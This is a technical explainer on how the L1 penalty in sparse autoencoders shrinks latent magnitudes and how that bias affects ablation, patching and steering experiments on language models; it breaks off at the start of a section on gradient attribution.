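# Correcting shrinkage bias before drawing causal conclusions from feature activations

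## Sparse autoencoders and the experiments made with their activations

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal state of a language model as a short list of active units, each with a number attached. Researchers use SAEs to work out what a model represents at a given point in a text. They then test that interpretation by changing one of the units and seeing what happens to the model's output.

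A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for every token, called the activation vector and written x here. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) mainly studies two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, whose activation vectors have 512 and 1,024 entries respectively. Single entries are hard to interpret because one entry often responds to several unrelated kinds of text.

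*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) sets out the two hypotheses from which most SAE work starts. The linear representation hypothesis holds that a model represents meaningful concepts, called features, as directions in activation space. The superposition hypothesis adds that a model can represent more features than its activation vectors have entries, because a high-dimensional space has room for very many almost perpendicular directions. The features then interfere a little, which does little harm as long as only a few are present on any one token.

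An SAE tries to recover those directions from activation vectors alone. Its decoder writes each vector as a weighted sum,

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_M d_M,

where b is a fixed offset and each dⱼ is a learned direction of length one. The M directions together form the dictionary, and M is usually much larger than the number of entries in x. The units of the SAE are its latents ("feature" stays reserved for the property of the model that a latent may or may not capture), and the non-negative number fⱼ is the magnitude of latent j on this token. The encoder computes all the magnitudes in one step, f = ReLU(Wx + c), where W and c are learned and the ReLU function turns every negative number into zero. Each latent thus takes a weighted sum of the entries of x and fires only if that sum clears a threshold. The latents with non-zero magnitude on a token make up its support, and the average size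 of the support is the SAE's L0.

The largest SAE that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, a production model from Anthropic, had about 34 million latents, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. Its reconstructions explained at least 65 per cent of the variance of the activations. The remainder, x − x̂, is the error term, and it affects the model's predictions. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the activations in layer 2 of Pythia-70M with their reconstructions, the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) rose from 25 to 40. They therefore had good reason to intervene by adding a vector, the edit, to x and leaving the error term in place.

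### The L1 penalty and the lasso

Training adjusts the encoder, the dictionary and the offset to minimise the following loss, averaged over many activation vectors:

L = ½‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁.

The first term of the loss is half the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is the L1 penalty, which is the sum of the feature magnitudes multiplied by a constant λ that the researcher picks. Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026) write the loss this way in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*. Many other papers omit the ½, and their coefficients must be halved to give the λ used here.

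Researchers use the sum of magnitudes as a proxy for the number of active latents, which they want to keep small. Gradient descent trains neural networks by following slopes, and a count has no slope to follow. The count stays the same while a magnitude shrinks from 5 to 0.01, then drops by one when the magnitude reaches zero. Finding the best reconstruction under an exact limit on the count is a combinatorial problem and is NP-hard in general.

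The L1 penalty has slope λ at every magnitude above zero. Suppose a latent is off, and let r be the part of x that the offset and the other latents do not reconstruct. Turning the latent on by a small amount δ improves the reconstruction term by about δ(dⱼ·r) and raises the penalty by λδ. If dⱼ·r is below λ, the total loss rises, so the best magnitude is exactly zero. A penalty on squared magnitudes would not do this, because its slope shrinks to zero as the magnitude does, and almost any latent could then lower the loss by turning on slightly.

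Fixing the directions at unit length also prevents training from cutting the penalty by halving every magnitude and doubling the length of every direction, which would leave the reconstruction unchanged. Templeton and colleagues let the lengths vary but multiplied each latent's penalty by the length of its direction, which prevents the same problem.

The L1 penalty stands in for a count of active latents, but unlike the count, it grows with their magnitude. A latent at magnitude 10 adds ten times as much to the penalty as one at magnitude 1, so training can lower the loss by slightly underestimating how active a latent is. The size of the underestimate depends on the penalty coefficient λ, and the data don't determine what λ should be. Cunningham and colleagues varied λ over a wide range and found a smooth trade-off between sparsity and accuracy, with no kink to suggest a natural value.

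Statisticians met this trade-off long before SAEs existed. *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso* (Tibshirani, 1996) introduced the lasso, a regression method meant to keep a few of many candidate predictors and drop the rest. It chooses the coefficients that minimise the sum of squared residuals while keeping the sum of the coefficients' absolute values within a limit. This is equivalent to minimising the squared error plus λ times that sum, where λ depends on the limit. In one of the paper's examples, which predicts a marker of prostate cancer from eight clinical measurements, the lasso kept the same three predictors as best-subset selection, a method that limits the number of predictors directly. But the two methods gave different estimates of the predictors' strength. Subset selection's coefficients tended to be larger than in the full least-squares fit, and the lasso's were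 smaller.

With the dictionary held fixed, finding the magnitudes for one activation vector is a lasso problem. The response is the activation x minus the offset, and its 512 or 1,024 entries are the observations, as patients were in the cancer data. The dictionary directions are the predictors, and the magnitudes are the coefficients. Unlike in the textbook case, the magnitudes cannot be negative, and there are far more predictors than entries to fit, which ordinary least squares could not handle without some limit on the support.

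An SAE solves the lasso problem only approximately. A lasso solver runs an optimisation for each new x, whereas the encoder makes one pass through a linear map and a ReLU. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes this as trading some precision for speed. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) adds that the loss of precision disappears only if the encoder is expressive enough, and trained well enough, to return an optimal code for every activation. A reported magnitude can therefore be off because the lasso solution is biased towards zero and because the encoder may overshoot or undershoot that solution. Lasso theory describes the target of training, but how close a given SAE comes to it has to be measured.

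### Ablation, patching and steering

Observing that a latent fires almost only on French text does not show whether later layers use it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts such claims by the three rungs of Judea Pearl's causal ladder: what occurs together, what changes when someone intervenes, and what would have happened in the same case under a different intervention. Evidence from one rung does not justify a claim on the next. In the paper's running example, if a layer's activations predict whether a model will refuse a request, we can conclude that refusal is decodable from that layer. To conclude that the layer affects refusal, we have to change the activations and see the refusals change, and even that result holds only for the conditions tested.

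Three kinds of intervention do most of this work.

Ablation sets a latent's magnitude to zero, or to its average over a reference set of prompts, then runs the rest of the model. It supports the claim that the model's behaviour on the tested prompts depended on the latent's contribution. Cunningham and colleagues found that ablating a latent that fires on apostrophes lowered the model's score for "s" as the next token more than its score for any other token, as one would expect if the model uses the latent to finish words like "let's".

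A weak ablation effect is harder to interpret because it has more than one possible explanation, even if the ablation removed the right amount. *Many Are My Names* (2026) notes that when several latents carry the same information, removing one leaves the others in place, so the ablation understates their combined effect. Larger components behave similarly. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) discusses backup components that take over when a main one fails, and cites a measurement in which the backup made up for about 70 per cent of the loss.

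Patching overwrites part of the model's state on one prompt with the value it had on another. The choice of prompts determines what the experiment tests. To study how a model completes "The Colosseum is in", Heimersheim and Nanda suggest taking activations from "The Louvre is in", which changes the landmark but keeps the language and sentence form the same. Copying from a prompt that lacks the behaviour into one that shows it tests whether the original value was necessary. Copying in the other direction tests whether the value is sufficient to restore the behaviour. The two tests can disagree. If either of two components is enough on its own to produce the behaviour, the first test detects neither and the second detects both.

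Experiments on latents copy a latent's magnitude from one prompt to another. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) use the prompts "The teacher" and "The teachers" and measure how strongly the model prefers "are" to "is". A latent's effect is the model's preference on the first prompt when the latent is set to its value on the second, minus its preference when the first prompt is run unchanged. This fully specifies the estimand, the exact quantity a study sets out to estimate, for one pair of prompts.

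Steering adds a multiple of a latent's decoder direction to x, or holds the latent at a chosen magnitude, often on text where it would not fire. It supports the claim that the intervention is enough to produce a behaviour. Templeton and colleagues held a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge at ten times its maximum magnitude, and Claude 3 Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge. They also held a latent for coding errors at three times its maximum, and the model made up an error message for correct code. Interventions this large take the model well outside its usual range, so they give little information about how much the latent contributes when it fires at ordinary strength.

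### Two regressions

This work uses two quite different regressions, and both involve magnitudes. They need separate names because it is easy to mistakenly apply a conclusion about one to the other.

**(A) The coding regression** explains one activation vector by dictionary directions:

x − b = f₁d₁ + … + f_M d_M + error term.

It has one response vector per token, and the magnitudes are its coefficients. This is the lasso problem described above.

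**(B) The outcome regression** explains a behaviour by latent magnitudes across many prompts:

Yᵢ = β₀ + β₁fᵢ₁ + … + β_M fᵢ_M + noise,

where Yᵢ might be the log-probability of the right answer on prompt i, and fᵢⱼ the magnitude of latent j on that prompt. Here the magnitudes are the predictors, and the coefficients β express how the behaviour varies with them. In practice researchers often fit it with one latent at a time, or with a short list.

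Shrinkage arises in the sparse autoencoder (A) and carries over to the regression (B), because (B) uses the autoencoder's feature activations as predictors. Fitting (B) with an L1 penalty also biases its coefficients β, and removing that bias does not correct the shrunken activations.

Neither regression is an intervention. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) show that an outcome regression can be a poor predictor of an intervention's effect. Their regression, which is similar to (B), related the model's log-probability for the answer to how far the final token's activation extends along a latent's decoder direction. They used the slope to predict the effect of ablating the latent. Across four pairings of a model with an SAE, the predicted change had the right sign in only 17 to 35 per cent of the ablations that had any effect, below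 the 50 per cent expected from random guessing. Predictions from the model's gradient, which measures how the output responds to a small change in x, had the right sign in 91 to 97 per cent.

Part of the reason is that natural prompts vary x only in certain directions. Two models could give identical outputs on every prompt in a data set and still respond differently to an edit that moves x in another direction. There are also simpler causes. For example, a regression that uses only the final token predicts no effect from ablating a latent that fires only on earlier tokens, whatever the true effect is. Perfectly correcting the magnitudes in (A) would not solve either problem.

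The correction is still needed because interventions use the magnitudes directly. In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) observe that the encoder of an ordinary SAE both detects which latents are active and estimates how strongly they are active. The L1 penalty is necessary for detection, but it only biases the estimates of strength towards zero. Templeton and colleagues list the same underestimation among the limitations of their own SAEs. These estimates set the size of the interventions whose effects researchers report. They determine how much a zero-ablation removes from x, how much a patch carries over from another prompt, and what "ten times the maximum" amounts to in a steering experiment.

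## How an L1 penalty shrinks magnitudes, and by how much

For a single latent, the size of the underestimate follows from the loss in two lines of algebra. Suppose that an activation, minus the offset, is exactly g times one direction of length one. The feature is present with strength g and nothing else is present. If the SAE reports magnitude f, the loss on that token is

½(g − f)² + λf.

The slope of this expression is f − g + λ, which is zero at f = g − λ. If g is below λ, the latent stays at zero.

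With g = 5 and λ = 1, an activation of 5, the correct value, gives a reconstruction loss of 0 and a penalty of 5, for a total of 5. An activation of 4 gives a reconstruction loss of 0.5 and a penalty of 4, for a total of 4.5. At 3 the total is 5 again, so the minimum is at 4.

The L1 penalty subtracts the same amount from every latent that stays active, so weaker latents lose a larger fraction of their magnitude, and no single multiplier can correct them all. At λ = 1, a latent of strength 10 loses a tenth of its magnitude, a latent of strength 2 loses half, and a latent of strength 0.8 drops to zero.

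### Overlapping directions

The result holds for a latent whose direction is perpendicular to every other active direction. Many directions in a dictionary overlap, so the general case needs some linear algebra.

Take one token with support S and error term r. As before, turning a latent up by a small δ gains δ(dⱼ·r) in reconstruction and costs λδ in penalty. For an active latent at the minimum the two cancel, so

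dⱼ·r = λ for every active latent j.

Ordinary least squares on the same support would make each of these products zero. Under the L1 penalty, the error term still contains a piece of every active latent. Solving for the magnitudes gives

f = f_LS − λG⁻¹**1**,

where f_LS holds the least-squares magnitudes, **1** is a column of ones, and G is the Gram matrix, a table of the cosines between the active directions. *Degrees of freedom in lasso problems* (2011) derives the version for coefficients of either sign, with a column of plus and minus ones in place of **1**. It also proves that, for almost every response, a small enough change leaves the signs and the selected set as they were. A small change in x therefore moves the magnitudes exactly as it would move the least-squares ones, at a constant distance from them.

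If the active directions are all perpendicular, G⁻¹**1** is a column of ones and each latent loses λ, as before. If two latents are active and their directions have cosine ρ, each loses λ/(1 + ρ). Each therefore loses 2λ at a cosine of −0.5 and two thirds of λ at a cosine of 0.5, where one latent's loss also accounts for part of the shortfall along the other's direction.

With three latents, the bias can change sign. Suppose d₁ and d₂ are perpendicular and d₃ has a cosine of 0.6 with both. The penalty then lowers the first two magnitudes by 1.43λ each and raises the third by 0.71λ. If all three have a least-squares magnitude of 5 and λ is 1, the lasso returns 3.57, 3.57 and 5.71.

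The third latent's activation increases because it can partly replace the other two at a lower total penalty. Raising f₃ by δ allows f₁ and f₂ to fall by 0.6δ each, which lowers the total penalty by 0.2δ. The only added reconstruction error comes from the small part of d₃ that d₁ and d₂ don't span, and this error is negligible for small δ.

Many small overlaps can together raise a latent's magnitude. Suppose its direction has cosine ρ with each of k other active latents' directions, which are perpendicular to one another. Its bias is then −λ(1 − kρ)/(1 − kρ²), which is positive whenever kρ exceeds 1, since the geometry keeps kρ² below 1. With 20 other latents at a cosine of 0.1, it gains 1.25λ. SAEs often have that many latents active at once, so we can't assume that every reported magnitude is too low.

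The L1 penalty always reduces the sum of the magnitudes, because the entries of G⁻¹**1** have a positive sum. It also reduces the length of the reconstruction (excluding the offset) below its least-squares value. A measurement that pools all latents will therefore show shrinkage even if some individual magnitudes are inflated.

The biases get much larger as the active directions approach linear dependence. With a cosine of 0.7 instead of 0.6 in the three-latent example, the third latent gains 20λ and the other two lose 15λ each, assuming those two are strong enough to stay active. At exact dependence, the magnitudes may no longer be uniquely determined. *The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness* (2012) proves that a lasso problem has either one solution or infinitely many, and that all of them give the same fit and the same total magnitude. The solutions can still divide that total differently among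 the latents. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) gives a sufficient condition for a single solution, which amounts to requiring that the directions whose product with the error term equals λ be linearly independent.

Some learned directions are nearly linearly dependent. Chaudhry and colleagues trained dictionaries on Pythia-70M with two methods other than a plain L1 penalty, and the most similar pair of directions had an average cosine between 0.94 and 0.99. This similarity affects magnitudes only if both directions in such a pair fire on the same token.

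### Reading the bias off a published loss

Papers scale the reconstruction term differently, so the same L1 coefficient can produce very different amounts of shrinkage. Rajamanoharan and colleagues credit Wright and Sharkey (2024) with drawing attention to shrinkage in SAEs. Wright and Sharkey's loss divides the squared error by d, the number of entries in x, and adds c times the sum of the magnitudes. Multiplying the whole loss by d/2 doesn't move its minimum and puts it in the form used here, with λ = cd/2. Their SAEs for Pythia-70M used c = 0.002 and d = 512, so an isolated latent's magnitude should shrink by 0.512.

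| Loss | Used by | What an isolated latent loses |
|---|---|---|
| ½‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁ | Chaudhry and colleagues | λ |
| ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁ | Rajamanoharan and colleagues, as printed | λ/2 |
| ‖x − x̂‖²/d + c‖f‖₁ | Wright and Sharkey | cd/2 |
| ‖x − x̂‖²/(dm) + λ‖f‖₁, where m is the average length of x | Rajamanoharan and colleagues, in their L1 runs on Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B | λdm/2 |

The last row explains why coefficients as small as 0.00001 can still cause visible shrinkage.

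Wright and Sharkey derived the value cd/2 from a toy model with a single feature, which has strength g on a fraction p of tokens and is absent from the rest. When the feature is present, the loss is lowest if the SAE gives it an activation of g − cd/2. This value doesn't depend on p, because tokens without the feature contribute nothing to the loss. The model therefore predicts that all surviving latents shrink by the same absolute amount, regardless of how often they fire.

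### What a trained encoder inherits from the lasso

These formulas describe the exact lasso solution, which the SAE's linear-plus-ReLU encoder only approximates. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* proves that such an encoder can't recover the codes perfectly in a setting where perfect recovery is possible. In that setting, at most K of N sources are active at once, with K at least two, and a linear map compresses them into fewer than N dimensions while preserving enough information for a solver to recover them. The encoder fails because its outputs before the ReLU are a linear function of x and so can't vary in more dimensions than x does, while the codes they have to match span all N dimensions. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) draws on this result and asks which better algorithms could scale to dictionaries with tens of millions of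 latents.

A hypothetical example from Rajamanoharan and colleagues illustrates the errors. The projection of x onto a latent's direction is around 2 when the feature is present, and interference from other features scatters it around 0 when the feature is absent. A ReLU encoder's single threshold determines both whether the latent fires and the point from which its strength is measured. With a threshold of 1 and a slope of 2, the encoder excludes most of the noise and correctly outputs 2 for a projection of 2, but it outputs 1 for a projection of 1.5 and 3 for a projection of 2.5. Weak activations therefore come out too low and strong ones too high.

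Chaudhry and colleagues give another reason to expect encoder errors. As the active directions become more alike, small changes in x can cause large changes in the lasso solution, and an encoder with weights of ordinary size can't reproduce those large changes.

So on any single token the encoder may land above or below the lasso value. On average, though, it can't escape the bias. Multiplying one latent's row of W and its entry of c by the same positive number rescales that latent's magnitude on every token. Training has not converged if any such rescaling would still lower the loss. Setting the slope to zero gives

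E[fⱼ(dⱼ·r)] = λE[fⱼ],

where E is the average over tokens. This is the earlier condition, dⱼ·r = λ, in averaged form. For a latent that never overlaps with the others in its support, dⱼ·r is simply the amount by which the encoder falls short of the least-squares magnitude. The average shortfall, weighted by magnitude, must equal λ however crude the encoder is. This assumes that the encoder is free to rescale each latent separately, as the ReLU encoder defined earlier is.

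### Norm ratios in Pythia-70M

Wright and Sharkey trained an SAE with 2,048 latents on each of the six layers of Pythia-70M, using text from OpenWebText. They divided the length of each reconstruction by the length of the original activation and averaged these ratios.

| Layer | L0 | Average norm ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.3 | 0.887 |
| 2 | 16.8 | 0.868 |
| 3 | 45.5 | 0.845 |
| 4 | 38.5 | 0.861 |
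| 5 | 49.8 | 0.868 |
| 6 | 80.7 | 0.995 |

In five of the six layers the reconstructions are 11 to 16 per cent too short, but not all of that gap is shrinkage. Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out that even an SAE with no bias produces reconstructions shorter than its inputs, unless the reconstructions are perfect. For example, a least-squares reconstruction that captures 80 per cent of an activation's squared length has a norm ratio of √0.8, or 0.89, without any penalty. When Wright and Sharkey retrained the decoder without the penalty, the ratios in layers 2 to 5 rose only to between 0.92 and 0.95, which is consistent with part of the gap having another cause.

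More recently, Chaudhry and colleagues reported that a plain L1 penalty reduced magnitudes by about 25 per cent on layer 3 of Pythia-70M, at an L0 of about 22. They compared the sum of the absolute entries of x̂ with that of x. On this measure, a TopK SAE, which keeps a fixed number of latents and has no L1 penalty, scored 0.954 at an L0 of 128. Here too, some of the 25 per cent loss would probably remain without any penalty on magnitudes.

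Wright and Sharkey also tested their toy model on individual latents in layer 5. They estimated how much the penalty had suppressed each latent from the growth in its contribution after the decoder was retrained. The results matched the prediction about strength fairly well. Stronger latents needed a smaller proportional correction (a correlation of −0.71 with the logarithm of strength), while the absolute correction was almost unrelated to strength (−0.08).

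The prediction about frequency was wrong. Latents that fired more often needed larger corrections, with correlations of 0.79 for the proportional correction and 0.57 for the absolute one. With strength held constant, both correlations were about 0.65. Holding frequency constant also revealed a correlation of 0.38 between strength and the absolute correction, so even the first prediction is only approximately right.

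The toy model has one feature and therefore no overlaps. The term λG⁻¹**1** allows different latents to lose different amounts, but it gives no general reason why frequent latents should lose more. Another possible explanation is that rare latents were not fully corrected, because retraining adjusts a latent's scale only on tokens where it fires. Wright and Sharkey warn that extremely rare latents may need more training than the 20 to 30 million tokens after which most of their runs had converged. (They also discuss regression dilution, a separate bias caused by noise in the encoder's input, but did not expect a change to the decoder to reveal it.) I would not treat the frequency result as a general property of L1 penalties until someone separates these explanations.

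### Relative reconstruction bias

Rajamanoharan and colleagues use a measure that avoids the main fault of the norm ratio. The relative reconstruction bias, γ, is the number by which to divide all of an SAE's reconstructions to bring them as close as possible, in squared error, to the original activations. It has a closed form:

γ = E‖x̂‖² / E[x̂·x].

A value of 1 means no overall rescaling would improve the reconstructions, and a value below 1 means they are systematically too short. A least-squares reconstruction has a value of 1 even if it misses much of x, because the part it misses is perpendicular to the part it captures.

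For an L1-trained SAE, the averaged condition on the encoder turns this into a formula that contains the penalty. Since x = x̂ + r, the denominator equals E‖x̂‖² + E[x̂·r]. Summing the condition over all latents gives E[x̂·r] = λE‖f‖₁. (The offset adds nothing, because it carries no penalty and training therefore drives the average error to zero.) Hence

γ = E‖x̂‖² / (E‖x̂‖² + λE‖f‖₁),

which is below 1 for every converged SAE with a positive λ and at least one active latent.

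The measured values fit this. The table gives γ for SAEs trained on the attention output of layer 20 in Gemma-7B, an open model from Google.

| L1 coefficient | L0 | γ | Best multiplier, 1/γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00009 | 10.8 | 0.715 | 1.40 |
| 0.00005 | 25.1 | 0.786 | 1.27 |
| 0.00003 | 50.3 | 0.841 | 1.19 |
| 0.00002 | 97.3 | 0.878 | 1.14 |
| 0.000015 | 148.6 | 0.867 | 1.15 |
| 0.00001 | 329.7 | 0.895 | 1.12 |

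Sparser SAEs shrink reconstructions more, with one small reversal in the trend. Even at an L0 of 330, which is too many active latents per token to interpret practically, the reconstructions are about a tenth too short. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues show the same trend for GELU-1L, a one-layer model, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, the conference version of the work.

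In Pythia-2.8B, γ ranged from 0.75 to 0.93 for attention outputs, excluding one SAE with almost no active latents. It ranged from 0.88 to 0.99 for the outputs of the MLP layers (the blocks that process each token separately) and from 0.92 to 1.02 for the residual stream (the running total that every layer reads and adds to). The higher values for the residual stream don't necessarily mean that its latents shrink less, because the reconstruction also includes the offset, which the penalty doesn't apply to. If a large part of every activation is the same on all tokens, the offset supplies that part without shrinkage and moves γ closer to 1.

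A few SAEs had values well above 1, the highest being 2.18 in the residual stream of Gemma-7B. By the formula, a converged SAE can't have a value above 1 on its training distribution, so these values suggest that training failed or was unfinished. All but one of the SAEs with values above 1 had fewer than 36 per cent of their latents alive, which is consistent with this explanation.

Because γ depends on squared lengths, strong activations dominate it. Suppose a latent fires alone, at strength 10 on half of its tokens and at strength 2 on the other half, with λ = 1. The SAE outputs activations of 9 and 1. γ is then 82/92, or 0.89, although the weaker activations have lost half their magnitude. Dividing by γ gives 10.1 and 1.1, which brings the strong activations close to their true strength but leaves the weak ones almost as wrong as before.

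### Too small compared with what

Synthetic data comes with known true magnitudes to check an SAE against, but a language model's activations do not. Chaudhry and colleagues, for instance, built test activations from 16 of 1,024 known directions, with strengths drawn between 1 and 3. For a real activation, "too small" can only mean smaller than the least-squares magnitude for a particular dictionary and support, and that benchmark changes when either of them does.

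The three-latent example shows how much the least-squares magnitude can depend on the dictionary. Let x, minus the offset, be 5d₁ + 5d₂ + 5d₃, with d₃ again at a cosine of 0.6 to the other two. If the dictionary contains all three directions, the least-squares magnitude of the first latent is 5. If it lacks d₃, the first two latents absorb part of d₃'s contribution, and the least-squares magnitude of each is 8. With λ = 1, an SAE with the smaller dictionary gives the first latent a magnitude of 7, which is 1 below the least-squares value for its own dictionary but 2 above the value for the larger one.

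The support, meaning the set of active latents, matters in the same way. Suppose two directions with a cosine of 0.5 are present at strengths 5 and 0.5, and λ is again 1. The weaker latent doesn't clear the threshold, so only the stronger one is active, at 4.25. Least squares on that support gives 5.25, because the active latent also accounts for part of the missing one's contribution. The shrinkage is therefore 1, but 4.25 is only 0.75 below the true strength of 5, so adding the shrinkage back would overshoot by 0.25.

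It is also unclear whether a better solver would come closer to what the model uses. Rajamanoharan and colleagues relay an argument that a network is unlikely to use features that only an iterative optimisation could read out of its activations, which would favour the simple encoder, but they leave the question open. They also question how many features have a continuous strength. They guess that most are essentially binary, such as whether a text is about basketball, and that the coefficient tracks the model's confidence.

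## How shrinkage enters ablation, patching and steering

Shrinkage affects an experiment only if the edit depends on the SAE's activation magnitudes. If a latent's direction d overlaps with no other active direction, and its strength (its least-squares magnitude on a token) is g, then its SAE activation is f = g − λ. The missing λ remains in x as part of the error term, which most interventions leave in place.

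The table gives the edit each intervention adds to x and the consequence of using f instead of g. Here f′ is the latent's magnitude on a second prompt, μ is its average magnitude over a reference set, p is the share of reference tokens on which it fires, f_max is its largest reported magnitude, and r is the error term.

| Intervention | Edit | Consequence of the missing λ |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-ablation, error term kept | −f d | Removes λ too little |
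| Mean-ablation, where the latent fires | (μ − f)d | Removes λ(1 − p) too little |
| Patching, latent fires on both prompts | (f′ − f)d | None |
| Patching, latent fires on one prompt | f′d or −f d | Edit too small by λ |
| Adding a fixed multiple α | αd | None |
| Holding the latent at k times its maximum, where it is silent | k f_max d | Edit too small by kλ |
| Zero-ablation, error term discarded | −f d − r | Removes all of g, along with everything else in r |
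| Projecting out the direction | −(d·(x − b))d | None, but the edit also removes what other latents contribute along d |

### Zero-ablation

Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, describes subtracting f d as the standard causal test of a single latent. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, ablate whole sets of latents by subtracting the sum of such terms. The reported magnitude sets the strength of an ablation, although *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), which compares ablations of matching latents in two SAEs, uses ablation "because it has no strength to tune".

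With λ = 0.5, a latent of strength 5 has a reported magnitude of 4.5, so ablating it removes 90 per cent of its strength and leaves 0.5 behind. A latent of strength 0.6 has a reported magnitude of 0.1, so ablating it also leaves 0.5 behind but removes only 17 per cent of its strength.

This can change which latent looks more important. Suppose the output falls by 0.1 for each unit of the stronger latent removed and by 1 for each unit of the weaker one. Removing each latent completely would lower the output by 0.5 and 0.6 respectively, so the weaker latent matters slightly more. The ablations lower it by only 0.45 and 0.1, so the weaker latent looks less than a quarter as important.

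Weak latents can have large effects in real models. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is" and ablated each active latent in turn. Latents for California, Los Angeles and the Lakers were among the five with the largest effects on the answer "Sacramento", but they ranked only 97th, 162nd and 70th by activation magnitude. Only three of the ten strongest latents were also among the ten with the largest ablation effects. Templeton and colleagues describe the prompt as somewhat cherry-picked.

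The Claude 3 Sonnet SAEs were trained with an L1 penalty, so shrinkage also biases these ablations. The L1 coefficient was 5 and the squared error was not halved, so an isolated latent loses 2.5. This is measured after rescaling the activations so that their average squared length equals their number of entries. Anthropic has not published that number, but if it were 4,096, the typical length would be 64. An isolated latent of strength 5 would lose half its magnitude. The three geographical and sporting latents reached the top five despite any such loss, but it may have kept other weak latents out.

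An example from Guo and colleagues also shows that the size of an edit can be a poor predictor of its effect. Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the continuation of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating one latent raised this to 0.403, while ablating another, with an edit four times as large, barely changed the original probability. They picked the example after seeing the results, so it shows only that such cases exist.

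When latents have overlapping directions, zero-ablation can also remove too much. In the earlier three-latent example, the penalty raised one magnitude from 5 to 5.71, so ablating that latent would remove 114 per cent of its least-squares contribution. An ablation effect is therefore not always an underestimate, even if the output is linear.

The proportional effect of shrinkage also depends on which token is measured. According to Noël, studies almost always measure a latent's effect on the token where it fires most strongly, which is where shrinkage removes the smallest proportion of its strength. With λ = 0.5, a latent loses 2.5 per cent at a peak strength of 20 and 25 per cent on a more ordinary token where its strength is 2. Measuring only at the peak largely avoids the bias but provides little information about the latent's usual contribution.

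Dividing each effect by the length of the edit cancels the bias completely if the output is linear. However, the result measures the effect per unit of magnitude rather than how much the latent contributes. Noël found that normalising this way can reverse the sign of a comparison on the same data.

### When partial removal has no effect

So far the output has been linear in the latent's strength, so removing 80 per cent of the latent produces 80 per cent of the effect. Now suppose the output is y = min(h, 1), where h is the latent's strength in x. The output rises with h until h reaches 1, then stays at 1.

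Let h = 5 and λ = 1. The reported magnitude is 4, so zero-ablation lowers h to 1 and y remains at 1. The experiment shows no effect, although removing the latent completely would lower y to 0. A stronger latent gives the same result because ablation always leaves λ behind. At h = 50, it removes 98 per cent of the strength and still leaves h at 1.

Other response curves hide the bias. If y = max(h − 1, 0), the output is already zero when h reaches 1, so the same incomplete ablation has the same effect as complete removal. To work out how wrong an ablation result is, we therefore need to know both the size of λ and how the model responds as the amount removed increases from f to g.

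Most evidence on the shape of real responses comes from larger edits. Guo and colleagues used the gradient to predict the effects of steering. For edits scaled to a latent's largest observed magnitude, the prediction had the right sign for nearly all latents. At five times that size, the actual effect per unit differed from the prediction by more than half for most latents. Responses are clearly curved over that range, but this doesn't establish how often they level off near zero, which is what matters for ablation.

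Measuring a yes-or-no outcome adds a threshold. Tiwari and colleagues counted how often an ablation changed Gemma-2-9B's answer between "True" and "False". Ablating 16 latents that ranked highly for both the model and a linear probe changed 13 per cent of answers, and ablating 54 changed 27 per cent. An answer counts as changed only if the difference between the two logits (the model's scores for the two words) changes sign, so an edit that moves the difference most of the way to zero is not counted. Their SAE had no L1 penalty, but in an SAE with one, shrinkage could make an edit slightly too small to flip an answer.

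### Mean-ablation and patching

The average that mean-ablation puts in place of f is also too low, but by less than λ, because the latent loses λ only on the tokens where it fires. If it fires on a share p of them, the average falls by pλ. On a token where the latent fires, the two errors partly cancel:

(μ_true − pλ) − (g − λ) = (μ_true − g) + λ(1 − p).

The ablation therefore removes too little, by λ(1 − p), assuming the penalty hasn't set the latent to zero on any reference token where it should be active.

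For most latents, mean-ablation is only slightly better than zero-ablation. In layer 5 of Pythia-70M, about 50 of the 2,048 latents in Wright and Sharkey's SAE were active on an average token. The average p, the fraction of reference tokens on which a latent fires, was therefore 2.4 per cent, and mean-ablation would keep about 98 per cent of the bias. Mean-ablation cancels a useful share of the bias when the reference set resembles the test prompts. If the latent fires on every reference token, p is 1 and the bias disappears.

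On a token where the latent does not fire, mean-ablation adds μ, which is too small by pλ. If mean-ablation is applied to every token in the reference set, the errors average to zero. Their effects on the output need not average to zero, because the model may be more sensitive to the latent on tokens where it fires.

Shrinkage also cancels in patching when the latent fires on both prompts. If a latent has strength 3 on one prompt and 5 on another, and λ = 0.5, the reported magnitudes are 2.5 and 4.5, so the difference is still 2. If the latent fires on only one of the prompts, the shrinkage doesn't cancel and the edit is too small by λ.

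Contrasting prompts often produce the second case. In the pair "The teacher" and "The teachers" from Marks and colleagues, a latent that detects plural nouns should fire on only one prompt. The bias therefore tends to remain for the latents of interest and to cancel for latents that detect what the prompts share.

Cancellation also requires the bias to be the same on both prompts, and overlap between latents can make it differ. Suppose a latent is isolated on the first prompt, but on the second it fires alongside another latent whose direction has a cosine of 0.5 with its own. Shrinkage lowers its activation by λ on the first prompt and by 2λ/3 on the second, so patching its activation from the second prompt into the first adds λ/3 too much.

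### Attribution by gradient times magnitude

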